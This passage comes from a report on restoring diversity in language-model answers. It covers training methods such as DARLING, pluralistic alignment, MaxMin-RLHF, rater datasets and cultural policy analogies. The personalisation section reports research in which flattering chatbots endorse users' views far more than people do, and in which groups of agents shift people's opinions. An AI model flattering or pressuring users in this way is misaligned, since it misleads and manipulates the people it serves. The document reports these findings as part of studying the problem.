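Putting this into the formula cancels p(y), so every good answer becomes as likely as the anchor. The bonus can be small. If "an attic" starts out 15 times as likely as "a tide" and β is 0.02, "a tide" needs a reward only 0.02 × log(15), or about 0.05 points, higher than "an attic" to become equally likely.

GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. However, the developer must set a threshold for a good answer and give up any preference among the answers above it. The formula also works on exact texts, so an attic described in rare words earns the same kind of bonus as a rare metaphor. Some of the added variety could therefore be only in the wording.

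*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by comparing meanings. In its method, DARLING, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a classifier trained on human judgements groups those that say the same thing. Training then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it. If six answers use the attic, one the tide and one a theatre, each attic answer differs from two of the other seven and keeps 2/7 of its score. An attic answer that scored 1.0 drops to 0.29, while a tide answer that scored 0.8 stays at 0.8 because it differs from all the others.

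| Distinct answers per request | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 5.28 | 2.95 |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.08 | 2.31 |
| After DARLING | 5.49 | 4.26 |

Before training, the larger model answered "Amazon" all four times it was asked where to shop for a leather wallet. After training, it suggested Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each. AI judges also preferred DARLING's answers to those from ordinary reinforcement learning. DARLING's creative writing did especially well on originality and avoiding cliché.

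The variety figures somewhat overstate DARLING's effect, because the benchmark's classifier and the one used in training learned from the same human judgements. DARLING also needs the extra training classifier and several answers per prompt. Because it compares a model's answers only with each other, two companies could both use it and still end up with the same assortment of answers.

An earlier method, from *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), changes which answers the model learns from. The model writes many answers, and a scoring system separates the good from the poor. Training then teaches the model to prefer the rarest good answer over the most common poor one, rather than the best over the worst, as is standard.

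Before this training, a small Llama model asked to invent a person chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. After standard preference training, the model produced 12 different first names per 100 valid answers, compared with more than 50 after training with the new method. When asked to list five words for a story, the model trained with the new method gave 75% more varied answers than the one with standard training, but its quality score was 6% lower.

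Those figures count different names and words, which a model can easily vary without having a new idea. For full stories, the comparable setting produced only 15% more distinct words than standard training. Li and colleagues tested the method with their classifier of meanings and found 4.34 distinct answers per request. That is well above ordinary reinforcement learning but below the model's starting point, so the method seems to slow the loss of ideas more than it adds new ones.

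### Training towards a chosen spread

A developer can also choose how varied a model's answers should be and train it to match. Skobelev and colleagues used people's own answers as the target, which could correct both too little variety and too much. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 survey examples, all four of their models repeated themselves at a rate within 10% of the human rate. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could make repetition worse. One model started close to the human rate, then repeated itself more than twice as often as people did, and later recovered.

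This method restores real differences of opinion, because the model learns both what people answered and how much their answers varied. Restoring variety in stories would be harder, since the developer would need many people's responses to similar prompts, and the model would also learn the clichés and weak endings in those responses. Skobelev's team tested only small models and didn't test whether the variety would survive later preference tuning.

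For contested questions, Dierking and colleagues propose stance-distribution matching, in which the developer chooses how often each side should appear, such as half individualist and half collectivist. One AI judge picks out the prompts where the choice matters, another rates which side each answer takes, and training penalises the model when the overall mix strays from the target. In theory, this keeps a low-scoring view from vanishing even when the KL penalty is very weak. So far the evidence is a preliminary test on one small Llama model. Its answers moved closer to the target on one cultural dimension while training rewarded a single side of another.

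The method would reach people who never name a perspective, but it may give them less variety than it seems to. It changes how often each side appears but leaves the answers within each side as concentrated as before. The penalty also applies to the mix across all relevant prompts, so a model could meet a 50/50 target by always siding with the individual on work questions and with the group on family questions. Everyone who asked the same question would still get the same view. Dierking and colleagues consider the overall mix the more natural target. Somebody also has to choose that mix, which is as much a political decision as a technical one.

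Two other approaches change the model itself. *Sample What You Say* trains a small model to give answers in its own stated proportions. This cut its sampling error from about 0.59 to 0.38, where zero is perfect. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores some of the base model's layers in the tuned model. On questions with many correct answers, this increased variety while keeping most answers correct, and adding verbalised sampling helped further.

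### Reaching people who never change a prompt

Few people will ask a chatbot for five answers with probabilities and then pick one at random. But as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, a company can set hidden instructions or rewrite requests before they reach the model. It could run verbalised sampling or Gacha Decoding in the background and show each user one result. Jang and colleagues tested a modest version of this idea for simulated surveys. They varied the wording of the question and the order of the options between calls, which reduced the error by 21% at no extra cost.

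A company might still hesitate because writing five answers to show one costs more, and a user who sees only one answer may prefer a safe, popular one. Variety would also be a nuisance in tasks such as filling in a form, so the product would have to recognise when people want it.

Meta's researchers have worked on the problem, helping to develop Gacha Decoding, DARLING and diverse preference optimisation. Those papers describe experiments, and outsiders can't easily tell whether any of these methods has shaped a released assistant. Geng found that without special prompting, two leading models released in spring 2026, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, still gave far less varied answers than they were capable of.

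## Whose approval should count, and can institutions protect variety?

A developer who can train a model towards any mix of answers still has to decide whose tastes the mix should reflect. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three aims that could replace a single pooled score. They would apply, for example, when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job abroad and move home to care for an ageing father.

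- Under Overton pluralism, the model sets out every reasonable answer, such as going home, staying put or paying for a carer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that a public considers acceptable.
- Under steerable pluralism, the model answers faithfully from whatever perspective the user names, such as a religious tradition.
- Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as some chosen population would. If 60% of that population would go home, six users in ten hear that they should.

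Showing the range of reasonable answers works well for advice, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a loose definition can present a fringe view as equal to a well-supported one. This approach also requires an answer long enough to include several views, so it doesn't help when someone asks for one short story. Steering the model helps only people who ask for it.

Training a model to match the range of opinions in a population is useful for simulating surveys, but it makes the personal advice each user gets depend on chance. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether the population should be all users, a local community or experts. People's opinions also reflect existing inequalities, so a model that copies them can reproduce old exclusions.

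### Two groups and three endings

Suppose 80 readers prefer hopeful endings and 20 prefer bleak ones. The 80 would rate a hopeful ending 9 out of 10, a bittersweet one 7 and a bleak one 2. The 20 would rate them 2, 6 and 9. The table compares four rules for choosing endings, including maximin, which picks the ending whose lowest group rating is highest.

| Rule | What the model writes | Average rating | Worst-served group's rating | Effective number of endings |
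|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Hopeful for everyone | 7.6 | 2 | 1 |
| Maximin | Bittersweet for everyone | 6.8 | 6 | 1 |
| Matching the population | Hopeful 80% of the time, bleak 20%, at random | 6.8 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Personalisation | Hopeful for the 80, bleak for the 20 | 9 | 9 | 1.6 |

Maximin triples the smaller group's rating and lowers everyone else's by two points. It adds no variety, because all 100 readers still get the same ending. Protecting a minority and protecting variety are therefore separate goals. Personalisation easily does best, but only because the example assumes the model knows which group each reader belongs to.

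Maximin also depends on how the developer divides readers into groups. If a single reader is added as a third group and rates the three endings 1, 1 and 2, the bleak ending now wins, because its lowest rating is 2 and the others' is 1, although 80 of the 101 readers dislike it. The rule also assumes that a 6 from one group means the same as a 6 from another, which developers can't establish from comparisons between answers.

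*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turns maximin into a training method. Preference data often don't record which group a rater belongs to, so the method has to infer it. It starts with one reward model per assumed group and assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each reward model on its assigned raters and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. While training the assistant, the method repeatedly identifies the group the assistant serves worst and trains it to score higher on that group's reward model.

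Their tests show why pooling needs an alternative. With equal numbers of raters from two opposed groups, a single reward model correctly predicted one group's choices 67% of the time and the other's 70%. When the first group had ten raters for every one in the second, the model's accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42%, worse than random guessing.

They then compared tuned assistants with the untuned model on three pairs of opposed groups. On average, the assistant trained on ten-to-one ratings won 55% of comparisons by the larger group's standards and 45% by the smaller group's. The maximin assistant won about 57% by both groups' standards. Pooling ratings from equal numbers of raters in each group achieved much of this gain, at 55% and 53%. GPT-4 simulated the raters and judged the comparisons, which used only 50 test prompts.

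In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Pooling produced positive but wordy reviews, while maximin produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the two preferences are compatible. There is less room for compromise when some raters prefer a story in which a boy drowns and others prefer one in which a stranger rescues him.

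### Recording who the raters are

Personalisation needs data on who prefers what. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, often about contentious subjects such as abortion.

The choice of raters changed which models did well. Compared with the overall ranking, a Llama model fell seven places among raters in Asia and a Mistral model rose seven among raters in Africa, though rankings from small samples were noisy. Kirk and colleagues also simulated panels that each chose one model for everybody. In the US data, panels of 100 white people tended to choose models that suited the whole population slightly better on average than those chosen by representative panels, but left non-white people worse off. Even the most popular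 model had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite among the up to four models they saw.

PRISM's participants all spoke English, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. But recruiting more varied raters isn't enough if they see only similar answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot about a loss. Some users want a reply that draws on their faith and others want a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, the ratings can't reveal that difference.

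The team, mostly at Meta, asked 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers that reflected different values. It also gave the same prompts to 21 models. In English, the models favoured secular values and self-expression so consistently that their answers aligned with only 41% of people's preference scores. Each person's score was based on a limited number of choices, so some of the variation between people is due to chance.

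Zhang and colleagues found that asking a model for four replies at once that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. They then fine-tuned models towards particular values, using an AI judge in place of human raters. Models tuned on ordinary sets of answers beat their original versions only about half the time, even when 21 different models had supplied the answers. Those tuned on the more varied sets won about 70–90% of the time.

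Meta used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of them are in languages other than English. PRISM has only one rater per prompt, but at least ten people rated the same answers for 2,582 of Community Alignment's prompts, so a developer can see whether raters split nine to one or five to five.

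### Reward models for countries

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), Oh, Deepak and colleagues used PRISM to train a separate reward model for each of seven countries, including Chile, Mexico and South Africa. They started from a general reward model and, in the full version of their method, discarded the comparisons where it already agreed with local raters. They gave less weight to the comparisons where it disagreed most strongly, which they thought were more likely to reflect errors or extreme views.

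The gains were modest. The general model predicted local raters' choices 58.6% of the time on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on all of a country's ratings raised this to 62.1%, and the best version of the new method reached 63.4%. With a larger starting model, the three figures were 62.6%, 62.9% and 63.0%.

The best version sided with local raters only 29% of the time on comparisons where those raters had disagreed with the smaller general model. Oh and colleagues didn't aim for a very high score because they think it could indicate a skewed model. But this caution also gives less weight to a community's preferences where they differ most from everyone else's.

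They warn that averaging by country "risks obscuring the views of internal minorities". Other Mexicans can outvote Indigenous Mexicans in a reward model for Mexico, just as raters from other countries can outvote Mexicans in a global one. The ratings were also all in English, so they leave out most people in Chile and Mexico.

Smaller communities have conflicts too. *LIVS* (2025) describes a project that collected local people's preferences about images of public spaces. About half the comparisons were neutral, and the researchers concluded that no single fixed model could resolve every local disagreement.

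### Expert and lay readers

Raters' training matters as well as their background. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading US graduate programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in passages of up to 450 words. Three AI models from 2024 received the same instructions and samples. The writers and 131 lay readers then judged pairs of human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work. In a further test, the AI passages came from versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on an author's complete works.

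| Share of pairs in which judges preferred the AI's writing | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 17% | 62% |
| Lay readers | 56% | 69% |

A developer would have had to change the prompted models' prose a great deal to please the writers, but would have had little reason to change it to please the lay readers.

Lay readers mostly praised writing that flowed and was easy to follow. One complained of "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. The writers paid more attention to narrative voice and imagery, and criticised passages that explained too much. After learning which passages AI had written, one writer worried that they had chosen "the easier as opposed to the more unique".

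Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, report a similar pattern with 516 general readers. These readers' agreement on the quality of prompted writing was only 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The low figure could reflect varied tastes or careless reading.

Training on expert approval could also narrow a model's writing. These writers came from similar programmes and agreed with one another more, so a model trained on their choices might converge on the style those programmes teach. Their judgement is also hard to automate. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) found that leading language models and reward models were close to chance at judging writing quality. The paper's reward model, trained on experts' edits, agreed with experts 66% of the time.

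Fine-tuning on books didn't use anyone's ratings, yet both groups preferred the resulting writing. Several models, each imitating a different author, might offer more variety than one model tuned to please any panel, but this experiment measured preference, not variety.

### What personalisation can cost

In the story endings example, personalisation increases variety across readers but gives each reader the same kind of ending every time. Someone who has only received hopeful stories may never discover a taste for bleak ones. Gârbacea, who argues for personal preferences over pooled ones, accepts this risk and calls it "value lock-in". A system tailored to a person's tastes can also manipulate them or infer private facts, such as their political views and health conditions.

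Flattery is a related danger. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' views almost 50% more than other people did, and users trusted and preferred these chatbots. A reward model trained on one person's ratings could learn which kind of flattery that person likes.

Models built for particular groups avoid some of these problems but can stereotype the groups' members. A Chilean who likes blunt answers may get whatever the average Chilean rater liked. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can hide differences among the people they describe. This happened when post-trained models played members of American political and religious groups.

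Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalisation", in which users could freely change style, tone and level of detail. Value-laden and sensitive subjects would need safeguards, such as letting people inspect and delete what the system has learned about them. Facts and safety rules would stay the same for everyone. Fiction is hard to classify under this scheme, because one company might treat a hopeless ending as a matter of style and another as sensitive content.

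### What levies, quotas and public broadcasters achieved

Governments have long tried to protect cultural work that the market neglects. France adds a tax of a little over 10% to cinema tickets, including those for Hollywood films, and spends the money on French cinema. Some of it goes to producers automatically, in proportion to their earlier films' takings, which favours hits. Committees award the rest to individual projects, so that money depends on the committees' taste rather than the audience's.

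With the system's support, France usually makes more than 200 films a year. French films account for around 40% of cinema tickets sold in the country, a larger share than German films have in Germany or Spanish films have in Spain. Those countries differ in other ways, so the levy doesn't fully explain the gap. Many French films also have small audiences. France's national audit office reported in 2023 that about a third of them sold fewer than 20,000 tickets.

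Quotas can raise the share of local work without adding variety. From 1996, French pop radio stations had to give at least 40% of their song plays to songs in French, and some complied by playing a few French hits over and over. In 2016, Parliament changed the rule so that once a station's ten most-played French songs make up more than half of its French plays, further plays of those songs don't count towards the quota.

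European Union rules adopted in 2018 require streaming services to fill at least 30% of their catalogues with European works and to display them prominently. The quota does not cover what subscribers actually watch, and a service can meet it with cheap old titles.

Public broadcasters can serve the drama and jazz fans whom competing commercial stations ignore. In a 2001 study of Dutch television, Richard van der Wurff and Jan van Cuilenburg found that moderate competition increased the variety of programmes, while fiercer competition reduced it. The best-known evidence on audiences is about news. James Curran and colleagues reported in 2009 that people in Denmark and Finland, which have strong public television, knew more about public affairs than Americans did. But comparing a few countries can't isolate the effect of broadcasting, and knowledge of the news is a poor guide to variety in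 drama or music.

Institutions can also support publishers by buying their books. Since the 1960s, Norway's arts council has bought copies of most new Norwegian fiction for public libraries. This guarantees small publishers some sales and makes unusual books available to readers, who may still not borrow them. As with French film, the effect on what gets made is easier to see than the effect on what people choose.

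### Proposals for AI

Publicly funded models are the nearest equivalent to public broadcasting. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. A publicly funded developer has less need to win the largest audience, but its model could still be repetitive if the developer uses the same post-training methods as everyone else. The model would also add little to the variety people encounter if few people used it.

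Gârbacea wants AI companies to regularly audit how their models serve different demographic groups, and calls for independent auditors. Such audits could reveal that a model serves some groups badly, but not that it gives many people the same metaphor. Outsiders can test for repetition by sending the same request many times, as Parikh did with 105 models, but only the companies can measure the variety in the answers their users actually receive.

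Ghosh and colleagues propose changing the interface instead. Their design shows several voices side by side, such as a sceptic, an optimist, a fact checker and a philosopher, and leaves the user to weigh them. This would reach people who never ask for another perspective. But the same model would typically supply all the voices, so they could differ in tone but share the same ideas.

Several AI agents can also put more pressure on a user than one. In an experiment by Song and colleagues, which Ghosh and colleagues cite, a group of agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did. Ghosh and colleagues add that researchers mostly evaluate pluralistic AI with automated scores or expert ratings, and seldom study how ordinary users respond to it.
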